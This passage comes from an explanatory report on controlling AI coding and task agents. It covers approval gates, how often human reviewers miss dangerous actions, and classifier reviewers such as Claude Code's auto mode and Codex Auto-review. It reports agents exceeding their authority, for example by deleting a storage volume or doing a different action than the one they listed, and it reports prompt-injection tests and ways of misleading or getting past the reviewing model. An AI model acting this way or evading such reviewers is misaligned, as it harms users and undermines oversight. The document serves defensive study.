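Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the path check on 999 artificial workflow plans. It accepted every sound plan and rejected every plan in which an approval was missing, of the wrong type or absent from one branch. They also rebuilt approval records from 271,035 past cases of code review, translation and writing assistance. In every case that included the approved content, the rebuilt copy matched its recorded fingerprint.

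This is evidence that the records can be complete and consistent. But the researchers generated the faulty plans themselves. They did not test whether an agent could get around the adapter, and they did not compare the design with an approval system in daily use. They also stress that a valid record does not mean the reviewer made the right decision.

### Keeping the credential and the answer out of reach

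The four conditions are useless if the agent can send the refund without the adapter. Bindschaedler and colleagues observe that before companies used agents, the person who approved a change to shared code usually held the credential needed to make it. With agents, a person reviews the change, but the agent's own process may hold the credential, so the change can go ahead without approval.

The refund credential must therefore be usable only through the gate. The company could give the payment key to the adapter alone and let the agent only request refunds. It could also block the agent's network access to the payment service and have a proxy forward only requests with a valid approval record. Alternatively, the gate could create a short-lived token for each approved action. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend such "just-in-time credentials" for high-impact actions.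 The token should work only for this refund, since a token that permits any refund for 15 minutes would let the agent pay a different payee.

The agent must also be unable to approve its own actions. Kodathala and colleagues argue that an approval protects an action only if someone who has taken over the agent still can't produce that approval. A "yes" in a chat fails this test if the agent can post messages there. An emailed approval link fails if the agent can read the manager's inbox, and an approval web page fails if the agent controls a browser in which the manager is logged in.

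In this design, the gateway sends the card directly to the user's phone. The user approves with a passkey, a credential stored on the phone that signs the action's fingerprint. The agent receives only a reference number. A company could start with something simpler, such as an approval page with a separate login, hosted on a computer where the agent does not run.

European payment law addresses a similar problem, because many people make and confirm payments on the same phone. The Commission's regulation requires banks to reduce the risk from a compromised device, including by using separate secure environments on that device. A reviewer who approves requests on the laptop where the agent runs needs comparable separation.

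### How much one approval can cover

The safest approval lets the agent perform one specific action once. Approving the refund tool for a whole session would cover requests that nobody has reviewed, as remembered network approvals do. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an attacker can exploit an outdated "allow" decision if software checks permissions only at startup.

A standing approval with tight limits can be a reasonable compromise. The payment regulation lets banks skip strong authentication for payees on a trusted list, but the customer must authenticate to create or change the list. A similar exemption covers a series of payments of the same amount to the same payee. Banks can also skip strong authentication for remote payments of up to €30 if the payments since it was last applied either total no more than €100 or number no more than five.

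Kodathala and colleagues apply the same idea to agents. A user can choose to "allow similar" actions, but the permission fixes every parameter except those it explicitly allows to vary within a limit, such as the amount. The recipient can never vary. Each permission covers one tool in one session, with an expiry time, a maximum number of uses and a maximum total. Since hotel refunds go to many guests, the company would need a slightly looser version. It might allow up to 20 refunds of $50 or less during one shift, each to the card that paid for the booking.

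A system can also reuse an earlier decision when the same material comes up again. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated that this would have avoided 0.9% of code reviews, 16.8% of translation reviews and 72% of decisions on writing suggestions. However, in about 38% of the avoided writing decisions, the person had decided differently. They also tried a rule that approved short, supposedly low-risk translations after automatic checks. Reviewers had made a different decision on about 63% of the additional translations it let through. Some of those reviewers had only smoothed the wording, but a company should still test such a rule against past decisions before relying on it.

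If a hotel closes suddenly, the agent may propose 40 refunds at once, and the manager would probably prefer one list to 40 cards. Under the payment regulation, the code for a batch must be specific to the total amount and the payees. The Central Bank of Malta asked whether the code therefore had to be specific to every account number, since a batch might contain thousands. The European Banking Authority's *Dynamic Linking for batch payments* says it does, and that changing, adding or deleting any account number invalidates the code.

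The rule on batches, read literally, would still let someone move money between listed payees, because the total and the payees would stay the same. The company's fingerprint should therefore also cover each amount. If the manager rejects one refund, the remaining 39 form a new batch with a new fingerprint. A batch should contain only one kind of action, so that an unusual item stands out.

For the largest payments, the company may want two reviewers. At the 13.6% catch rate from the earlier examples, two people working independently would stop 1 − 0.864² = 25.4% of dangerous requests. If 1% of $4,800 refunds were going to the wrong person, the expected loss without review would be $48 per refund, and the second reviewer would prevent about $5.64 of it, which may barely cover the cost of their time. The real gain could be smaller, because each reviewer may rely on the other to look carefully.

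A second reviewer is more useful if they check something the first reviewer doesn't. One person could confirm that the company owes the money while the other calls the guest about the account. Both should approve the same fingerprint, and the gate should reject two approvals from one person. *Guarded Commits* covers only one decision-maker per gate and leaves open how to handle reviewers who have conflicts of interest or are not independent.

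### Who answers for the decision

The six agencies tell organisations to assign responsibility for errors clearly. Putting all of it on the person who clicked "approve" would be unfair, because that person may have had ten seconds to decide and a misleading card to go on. The finance manager can reasonably answer for how she judged what the card showed. The owner of the refund policy should answer for which refunds reach the finance manager and how many she has to review in a day, and the engineers should answer for whether the card was accurate and the gate worked.

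To tell these failures apart afterwards, the company needs a record of what the manager saw. In *Guarded Commits*, the record includes the evidence shown, the reviewer's identity, the policy version, the times and the version of the software that displayed the request. If $4,800 goes to a stranger, an investigator can check whether the card showed the new account. The agencies also advise running agents in environments that cannot write to the logs, because an agent that could edit the record could make a refund nobody approved look like the manager's mistake.

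## How well people catch dangerous actions

The finance manager can stop a bad refund only if she notices that something is wrong with it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the most direct measurement of how often reviewers notice. In Anthropic's test, people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, and auto mode's reviewing model, which Anthropic calls a classifier, caught 89%. Anthropic published the piece on 7 August to explain that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August.

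### The test with 1,053 people

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it never ran anything dangerous. Anthropic also had the classifier judge the same commands.

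The testers refused 143 of the commands, and the classifier blocked 937. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved and allowed only 6 that a tester had refused. The rest of the table follows by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

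A company that stopped every command caught by either the classifier or these reviewers would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. The classifier alone would have stopped 89.0%, so adding these reviewers gains almost nothing.

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%. They would have caught about 16 if they had spotted these as often as they spotted the others. Some commands were presumably hard for both the testers and the classifier to recognise, though Anthropic does not list them. As with a second human reviewer, a person who backs up a classifier should therefore check something it doesn't, such as a preview of the effects.

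The testers also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat.

### Weaknesses of the study

The testers had nothing to lose by approving a deletion in a stranger's test environment, so the study probably understates how carefully people guard their own systems. But the task should also have been easier than real work, because the testers knew they were being evaluated and the commands were clearly dangerous, whereas an agent's real mistakes often look like sensible next steps.

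It is also unclear how many of the testers could read a shell command. The article's text calls them "professional testers", but its chart caption, which the programmer Willison (2026) describes on his blog, calls them developers.

Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused harmless prompts. Without that figure, the 13.6% catch rate is hard to interpret, because a tester who refused one prompt in seven at random would catch about 14% of the dangerous ones. People refuse only 3% of prompts in ordinary use, which suggests the testers could tell some dangerous commands from safe ones, although the two groups were different people doing different work.

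The fall from 17% to 5% needs the most caution. Anthropic does not say whether the vendor randomised the position of the dangerous prompt, or how many testers saw it late. Testers who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so the late group may have contained more careless testers. Approval fatigue would produce such a fall, but differences between the early and late groups could explain part of it.

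Anthropic's interest in the result is a bigger concern than chance. It designed the comparison, and the option that did better was a feature it was about to switch on for most of its users. With 1,053 testers, the sampling error is only about two percentage points either way. Willison accepts that asking people to approve every few steps does not produce safe behaviour, but he points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands. He also asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection. No outside group seems to have repeated the tester study.

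The closest independent evidence is more favourable to people. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. The agent took 18 actions, of which 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet. The 34 people whose approval was required for every action blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones, spending an average of about eight seconds on each decision.

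Several differences could explain why this figure is more than four times Anthropic's. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. The session had 18 prompts, too few for much fatigue. More than a third of the actions were excessive, so people had reason to expect trouble, and supervising the agent was their whole task. The two studies also measured different things. Yan's excessive actions included a harmless phone call to the airport, which 30 of the 34 people allowed. Excluding that call, participants blocked about 68% of the excessive actions.

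Anthropic's 13.6% is therefore best treated as an estimate for people clicking through technical prompts in a project that isn't theirs. Yan's result suggests that reviewers given a few readable requests can do much better, though nobody has tested the same dangerous commands under both conditions.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from 93% in its earlier article on auto mode. It takes the higher figure as a sign that many people approve prompts reflexively. They may, but the approval rate alone isn't enough to show this, because most of the commands are probably harmless.

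Suppose 10 of 1,000 prompts are dangerous. A careful reviewer might refuse all 10, along with 20 harmless commands that she would prefer the agent to handle differently, and so approve 97%. A reviewer who refuses 30 prompts at random also approves 97% but catches fewer than one of the dangerous commands on average. Telling these two reviewers apart requires knowing which prompts were dangerous, as Anthropic did in its tester study.

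Users reject plans much more often, turning down 39% of those Claude presents for approval. This shows that they do not approve everything they are shown, but it does not by itself show that they pay more attention to plans. A plan offers more to disagree with, and a user may reject one because it uses the wrong library, without seeing any danger in it.

The 97% approval rate also excludes commands that people have chosen not to review. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any Python or JavaScript program. About 62% of users had either turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. If users exempt routine commands first, the commands that still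 trigger prompts should be riskier than average, which makes a 97% approval rate more worrying. But the users who still see prompts may also be more careful.

Many reports of damage by AI agents involve users who had turned off review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let actions run without a prompt. In 31, the prompt lacked information the user needed to decide. For example, a prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run. Some reports involved both problems. People who lose files are more likely to write about it than people who avoided a loss because of an approval prompt, so these counts don't measure how often approval works.

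### Approval fatigue in everyday work

In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they had become less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review when rushed. The study concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. A harness that learns from a user's past approvals could therefore permanently allow kinds of actions that the user approved only out of habit or fatigue.

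Developers who carefully review an agent's code do not necessarily review its approval requests as carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and asked how often they approve seven types of action without close review. Overall, 64% said they often did so for at least one type. The share was 61% among developers who carefully review most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The highest share for a single type was 36%, for access to the internet and outside services. For reading passwords and other sensitive files, it was 21%.

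Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful either. Of those who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many incidents they hear about and how many prompts they approve. Developers working on systems whose failure could injure people or disrupt operations also reported less careful approval than others for six of the seven types of action. The data are self-reported, and the sample does not represent all developers. Still, a company should not expect a security briefing to make people review actions carefully.

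Wu and colleagues cite work on security prompts, from long before anyone used coding agents, which found that people pay less attention to a warning each time it reappears. Psychologists call this habituation. The work also found that displaying a request does not ensure that anyone understands it.

Habituation may also build up over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public software projects. Across 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% in the early half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the late half. The average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 in the first tenth of reviews, ordered by the reviewer's experience, to 0.79 in the last tenth. Reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most.

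The agents may have improved, since all of the main ones received updates during the study. A reviewer who sees better code should approve more of it and comment on it less. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality, so they cannot rule out this explanation. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient about everything. But this would also happen if the agents' code had improved and the people's had not. The reviewers also took longer to respond, with a median of 13.5 hours in the late half compared with 3.9 in the early half. Yu and colleagues interpret this as a growing backlog, not slower and more careful reading.

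### Cutting the number of prompts

If people pay less attention as they see more prompts, the obvious remedy is to ask less often. The table uses Anthropic's two catch rates to roughly compare a session of 10 prompts with one of 100, where each session contains the same dangerous action. Anthropic gives no rate for the middle of a session, so the table assumes a catch rate of 17% for the first 50 prompts and 5% for the next 50. It also assumes that fatigue causes the drop and that each prompt takes 30 seconds.

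| | 10 prompts | 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate if the dangerous action could come at any point | 17% | 11% |
| Catch rate if it comes last | 17% | 5% |
| Reviewing time | 5 minutes | 50 minutes |

The shorter list is better only if the dangerous action is still on it. Let *k* be the chance that the team's rules keep the dangerous action among the 10 prompts rather than letting it run unreviewed. The catch rate is *k* × 17%, which beats 11% only if *k* is above about 65%, so a team that drops 90 prompts carelessly can end up less safe than one that asks about everything. The prompts to drop are those for sandboxed or reversible actions.

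Even a reviewer who caught 17% of dangerous actions would miss five out of six. Reducing the number of prompts helps most if the team spends the saved time on the remaining ones. A reviewer with 50 minutes could spend five minutes on each of 10 requests, long enough to read a preview or phone a guest. Anthropic's testers saw only ordinary permission prompts, so the study doesn't measure how much this extra time would raise the catch rate.

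*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches a similar result with a model of a reviewer who tires. The safest share of actions to refer to the reviewer is less than 100%. These are modelling results, not observations of people, and the best share depends on how quickly the reviewer is assumed to tire.

In Yan's experiment, people did not block a larger share of excessive actions when they had fewer actions to review. For a second group, a model approved 8 harmless actions, leaving people to review the other 10, including all 7 excessive ones. They blocked 53.9% of the excessive actions, slightly less than the group that reviewed all 18. The sessions were so short that reviewing all 18 may have caused little fatigue.

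A third group wrote standing rules before the simulated day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. They then approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they saw, compared with 40.3% in the group that approved everything one at a time. Writing the rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan recruited some of this group later than the others, so the groups may have differed. All three groups reported a similar, high sense of control, so a team cannot judge its approval step by asking reviewers whether they feel in control.

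### Approving plans instead of commands

The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests asking people to make fewer but larger decisions. A hotel manager can judge a plan such as "merge duplicate accounts, keeping all bookings", but not the database commands that carry it out. Reviewers also see the plan before the agent has done any work, when it is still easy to change.

This matches what developers already watch for. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they step in while an agent is working, 65% said it had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, 51% said it had changed more than they asked, and only 34% said it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Dangerous commands may be rarer than misunderstandings, so this does not prove that people overlook them. But people seem more ready to judge whether an agent is doing what they wanted than whether a particular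 command is safe, and reviewing a plan lets them make the first judgement directly.

Approving a plan does not ensure that the agent follows it. In a preliminary study of eight people supervising commercial agents, *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), the most frequent error was that an agent listed one action but did another. One AI travel agent listed that it had clicked 4 July as the start date, but the screenshot showed 9 July. A plan can also leave out the dangerous detail, as a plan to "clean up the test environment" would have done at PocketOS.

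Plan approval therefore works best as an addition to approval for irreversible actions. The hotel company might have the manager approve the plan for merging accounts, then ask for her approval again before the migration runs on live data, with a preview to compare with the plan. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected diffs (listings of exactly what changed) were less likely to approve destructive commands or production changes without close review.

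### Choosing when to ask

Most of the commercial agents Zhou and colleagues examined ran a whole task before the user could confirm the result, so an early mistake wasted all the work after it. Checking every step avoids this but takes so long that one participant said, "I'd rather do it myself." Zhou and colleagues built a model to find when during a task a check would save the most time.

The model starts from how people dealt with errors in the preliminary study. They confirmed whether the result looked right, diagnosed where it had gone wrong, corrected the agent and waited while it redid the work. Let *i* be the last step that the user has confirmed and *j* the step after which the agent will next ask. For each possible *j*, the expected time from that point on is:

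time to confirm + Σ *P*(*m*) × (time to diagnose, correct and redo) + expected time for the rest of the task

Here *P*(*m*) is the chance that the first error occurs at step *m*, and the sum covers every step from *i* + 1 to *j*. If the agent gets each step right with probability *p*, then *P*(*m*) = *p*^(*m* − *i* − 1) × (1 − *p*). The program works backwards from the end of the task and picks the *j* with the lowest total for each starting point.

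One task in the main experiment was filling an online shopping cart, which took eight steps of about 20 seconds each. The model used an assumed accuracy of 87.5% per step, which gives the agent a 0.875⁸, or about 34%, chance of finishing without an error. If the agent makes a mistake at step 2 and the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo seven steps, taking 140 seconds. If the user also checks after step 4, the agent redoes only three, taking 60 seconds. But if the mistake comes at step 7, the agent redoes two steps either way, so the extra check only adds time.

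Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents doing shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 228.9 seconds, 13.54% less than the 264.7 seconds they took when people checked only at the end. The schedule reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. Each check was also quicker because people had fewer steps to review. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the extra checks.

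The model minimises time rather than harm, and it assumes that a person who checks a step always recognises an error. That assumption looks optimistic given Anthropic's results and the preliminary study, in which participants missed an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. The checks also come after the agent has acted, so they suit work that it can redo. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is, but they did not test any.

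The results support checking reversible work early. If the hotel company's agent is rewriting the descriptions of 200 hotels as drafts, the reviewer should look at the first few before the agent writes the rest. A misunderstanding at the start will probably affect all 200, and the reviewer is less likely to be tired early on.

### Keeping reviewers attentive

Some requests will still need human review, and companies can organise that work to limit fatigue. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends rotating people between tasks and choosing reviewers with the expertise to evaluate what they see. It also advises against assigning reviewers who benefit from approving the work. For example, a manager whose bonus depends on clearing refunds quickly has a reason to check them less carefully.

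Yu and colleagues suggest a second inspection when one reviewer has approved many requests in a row. Such runs are an easy way to choose which decisions to recheck, though they don't prove carelessness, since every request may have been harmless. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also proposes planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them. This directly measures how often reviewers catch errors, which an approval rate does not. Reviewers who know that some requests are tests also have a reason to read them all.

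## Using a model to review actions before they run

A model can review thousands of requests without tiring, so Anthropic and OpenAI now both let one approve or reject actions in place of the user. Anthropic introduced its version, Claude Code's auto mode, in March 2026 for people who would otherwise have turned permission checks off. By November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise. Unattended runs still started in manual mode.

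### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* sets out a fixed order of checks for each tool call, and the first check that applies settles the matter:

1. The harness looks for a permission rule that somebody has written. A "deny" rule blocks the call, an "ask" rule prompts the user, and an "allow" rule lets the call run.
2. If no rule applies, the harness allows file reads and edits inside the project. Developers can see and reverse those edits through version control. Edits to a few protected files, such as Claude Code's own configuration, still need review.
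3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools. A fast filter gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to block if in doubt.
4. If the fast filter wants to block the call, the same model reads the same material again and reasons about it before making the final decision.

The agent at PocketOS ran in Cursor, so auto mode wasn't involved in that deletion. If the file with the Railway token was in the project folder, auto mode would have let the agent open it without review. The `curl` command would have gone to the classifier, whose current default rules block the deletion of a stored resource that the agent didn't create and the user didn't name.

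The classifier is instructed to judge a command by what it would do, even if it looks harmless. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier judges the script's contents. Anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and Anthropic gives "can we fix this?" as an example of a question that does not authorise any action. By that standard, Andrew's question about the gym's waiting list did not authorise the agent to cancel a stranger's place.

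A company can add its own rules in ordinary prose. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* distinguishes "hard" block rules, which apply whatever the user says, from "soft" ones, which the user can override by asking for exactly the blocked action. For example, "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, but "force-push this branch" does. The built-in hard rule blocks sending data outside the company.

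### What the classifier sees

The classifier reads the user's messages and most of the agent's tool calls. It now also reads `CLAUDE.md`, a file of standing instructions for the project. The harness removes the agent's messages and tool outputs from the classifier's input.

The classifier isn't shown the agent's messages because they might lead it to a bad decision. At PocketOS, the agent said afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. If it had written "this volume belongs to staging" beforehand, a classifier that read the message might have treated the claim as true. Without the message, the classifier would have seen a routine task in staging followed by a command to delete a storage volume.

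The classifier doesn't receive tool outputs because planted instructions usually arrive through them. If a web page contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to an outside address, the classifier doesn't receive that page. It has evidence only that the agent is about to send the passwords to that address and that the user didn't ask for this.

Withholding tool outputs also prevents the classifier from checking facts. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to delete job abc123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up that name or invented it. It also can't see the value of a variable that came from an earlier command's output, so by default it blocks forced deletions that target such a variable. The agent can then retry with the exact path written out.

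The harness can supply some missing facts. Before a command that might discard unsaved changes, Claude Code runs `git status` and shows the classifier whether any exist. Like the details on the finance manager's approval card, this information comes from software rather than from the agent's account of its work.

Anthropic also tested the classifier with other combinations of inputs. Adding the agent's messages and tool outputs made it worse at catching overeager actions. When given only the tool calls, without the user's messages, it missed the fewest overeager actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

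OpenAI chose differently for Auto-review, the equivalent feature in Codex. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewing model sees the agent's visible messages and relevant tool outputs, but not its hidden reasoning, and can look up missing facts with read-only checks. Such a reviewer might discover that a volume holds production data, but text planted in the material it reads can also reach it. Anthropic's comparison used a small test set and its own product, so it doesn't show which choice is better elsewhere. *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), by Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, describes what the reviewer sees as a trade-off that every developer of such a reviewer faces.

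Letting the classifier read `CLAUDE.md` has a similar drawback. A line such as "never force push" guides both the agent and the classifier, but a bad line can mislead both. This is another reason to require approval for edits to rules files.

When one agent delegates a task to another, its instruction appears where the user's message normally would, so everything the second agent does looks authorised. Claude Code therefore has the classifier check the task before the second agent starts, while the user's real request is still visible. When the second agent finishes, the classifier also reviews its history, and the harness attaches a warning to the results if the classifier finds a problem.

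### What happens after a refusal

In an interactive session, Claude Code normally notifies the user when the classifier blocks an action, and the user can retry it with manual approval. If the classifier blocks actions three times in a row or twenty times in total, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to showing permission prompts until the user approves the prompted action.

Nobody is available to ask during an unattended run. In March, Anthropic said that Claude Code ended such a run when it reached the limit. By September, Anthropic had changed this so that Claude keeps working without running the blocked action. An overnight agent can then finish whatever doesn't depend on that action. But repeated refusals may mean that the agent has misunderstood its task or that an attacker has redirected it, and letting it continue gives it more chances to do damage. A company should at least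 have its monitoring alert someone to repeated refusals.

Codex is stricter. It stops the agent's current turn after the reviewing model rejects three actions in a row, or ten of the last 50 it reviewed in that turn. A user can approve a single retry of a blocked action, but the reviewing model still checks the retry and may reject it again.

Users can also set limits in conversation. If a user writes "wait until I review before deploying", the classifier blocks deployments until the user lifts the restriction. Typed instructions had less force at Replit, where it seems only the agent had to heed them. The limit can still be lost, because Claude Code shortens long conversations and may drop the message that contained it. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that needs a guarantee.

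### The error rates from March 2026

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Error measured | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

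The fast filter alone would have blocked about 850 of the 10,000 real calls, and adding the slow check cut that to about 40. But with the slow check, the classifier also missed more of the dangerous actions, including 57 of the 1,000 leaks instead of 18.

The trade-off looks sensible when dangerous actions are rare. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 calls are dangerous and the classifier misses 17% of them. The two stages together block about 8 of the 10, along with 40 harmless calls. Without the slow check, the filter would stop one more dangerous call and 810 more harmless ones. Reviewing those extra calls at 30 seconds each would take a person nearly seven hours. At the testers' 13.6% catch rate, that person would probably still approve the dangerous one.

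The 17% figure is the most relevant to everyday accidents, but it is based on only 52 actions, of which the classifier missed about nine, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so they exclude any dangerous actions that nobody noticed. The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when it was tested and now runs on Sonnet 5 by default, so its current error rates may differ.

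In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but treated a vague request as consent. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a pull request), it accepted this as permission to force-push. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one later. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions, but the drawbacks of each fix outweighed the benefits. The launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, had already warned that risky actions might get through when the user's intent was ambiguous.

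The user is well placed to catch this mistake because they know what they meant by "clean up". A team can avoid relying on the classifier's guess by writing ask rules for the few commands where a misreading would do serious damage, such as force-pushes.

When mistakes would cost less, the classifier can review actions that would never justify interrupting a person. Asking a person to approve one of the risky file edits considered earlier, each with a 0.1% chance of a $10,000 loss, prevented an expected $1.36 in losses and cost $1 of that person's time. A classifier that catches 83% of dangerous actions prevents an expected $8.30 and adds only a short delay and some computing. It also leaves people more attention for other requests. Auto mode does not review most edits inside the project, but the same calculation applies to shell commands.

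### Codex Auto-review

According to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI gave the job of reviewing actions to a separate model because the main agent's purpose is to finish the task, which creates pressure to treat an approval step as an obstacle. The reviewing model only has to decide whether a request should go ahead.

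Codex relies more on its sandbox than Claude Code does. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewing model approved 713 of the remaining 720 and refused 7. After four of those refusals the agent found a safer approach, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. In manual mode, all 720 actions would have interrupted a user for approval.

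An approval rate of 99% is as weak as evidence of safety as the 97% rate among Claude Code's users. Trębacz and colleagues tested safety mostly on synthetic cases. The reviewing model refused 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection, but the second figure covers only three types of attack. Across all the types tested, including destructive deletions, the model refused 90.2%, though they attribute most of the extra misses to cases that weren't serious enough to block. These rates aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's because the two companies used different test cases.

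OpenAI also found ways to mislead the reviewing model in its own attack tests, and Trębacz and colleagues do not expect this kind of system to offer firm guarantees. They add that it does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its aims. Such a model could make a harmful request look routine, or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not check actions.

The damage from a wrong verdict also depends on the sandbox. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, so a shell command that the classifier wrongly allows runs with the user's full access. If a developer turns the sandbox on, the classifier also decides whether to allow requests for network access from inside it. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted users' files. Sottiaux said this happened most often when people had given Codex full access,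 with neither the sandbox nor Auto-review switched on. This is consistent with the two controls helping, but he gave no figures for how many people use Codex that way.

### Later tests of auto mode

Anthropic published more evidence in August for making auto mode the default. Besides the tester study, it described an attack test by Apollo Research, a comparison of real sessions, and a prompt-injection test by Trajectory Labs.

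Apollo Research spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting. The share of all the attacks that the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%.

Those totals include attacks that Anthropic had seen, so a second set that Apollo Research withheld is better evidence. On that set, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught. If the earlier version also missed 12% of this set, the improved one missed about 8%, so most of the gain appears to extend to unfamiliar attacks. Anthropic cautions that the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so 7% is not the miss rate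 in ordinary work. Apollo Research calls the exercise a pilot and reports no miss rates in its own account.

Anthropic compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

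These are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not report what share of all sessions it flagged in each mode. If it flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious harm would have occurred in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, so auto mode would have the higher rate. The flagging rates could well differ, because agents in auto mode work longer between interruptions and so have more chances to trigger a flag. People also chose their own mode, so the two groups probably did different work. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that auto mode caused the difference.

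Anthropic commissioned the Trajectory Labs test, which ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as fraud or the theft of sensitive data.

| Product and model | Attacks that succeeded with permission checks off | Attacks that succeeded with a model reviewing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, with recent Claude models | 0.09% on average | 0% |
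| Codex, with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The attack success rates without a reviewer matter more for judging the reviewers than the headline comparison of 0% against 5.83%. Recent Claude models resisted almost every attack without a reviewer, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. In Codex, successful attacks fell by more than two-thirds with Auto-review on, but Auto-review may not account for the whole drop, because turning the checks off also removes the sandbox. The test is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic's classifier is better than OpenAI's, although it is good evidence that these Claude models resisted these attacks.

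Its results may also be out of date. The test used the versions available on 17 July 2026, and Anthropic notes that OpenAI had since released a new Auto-review that could change the outcome. Trajectory Labs also connected both products to a browser through its own software, which left out the safeguards in the companies' own browser tools. The zero successes in 720 attempts are weaker evidence than they appear, because the attempts were repeats of 72 scenarios. With no successes across 72 scenarios, up to about 4% of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable.

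According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, an outside researcher later reported getting past auto mode, and Anthropic replied that the feature was best-effort and not a security guarantee.

### Should a model decide when to ask a person?

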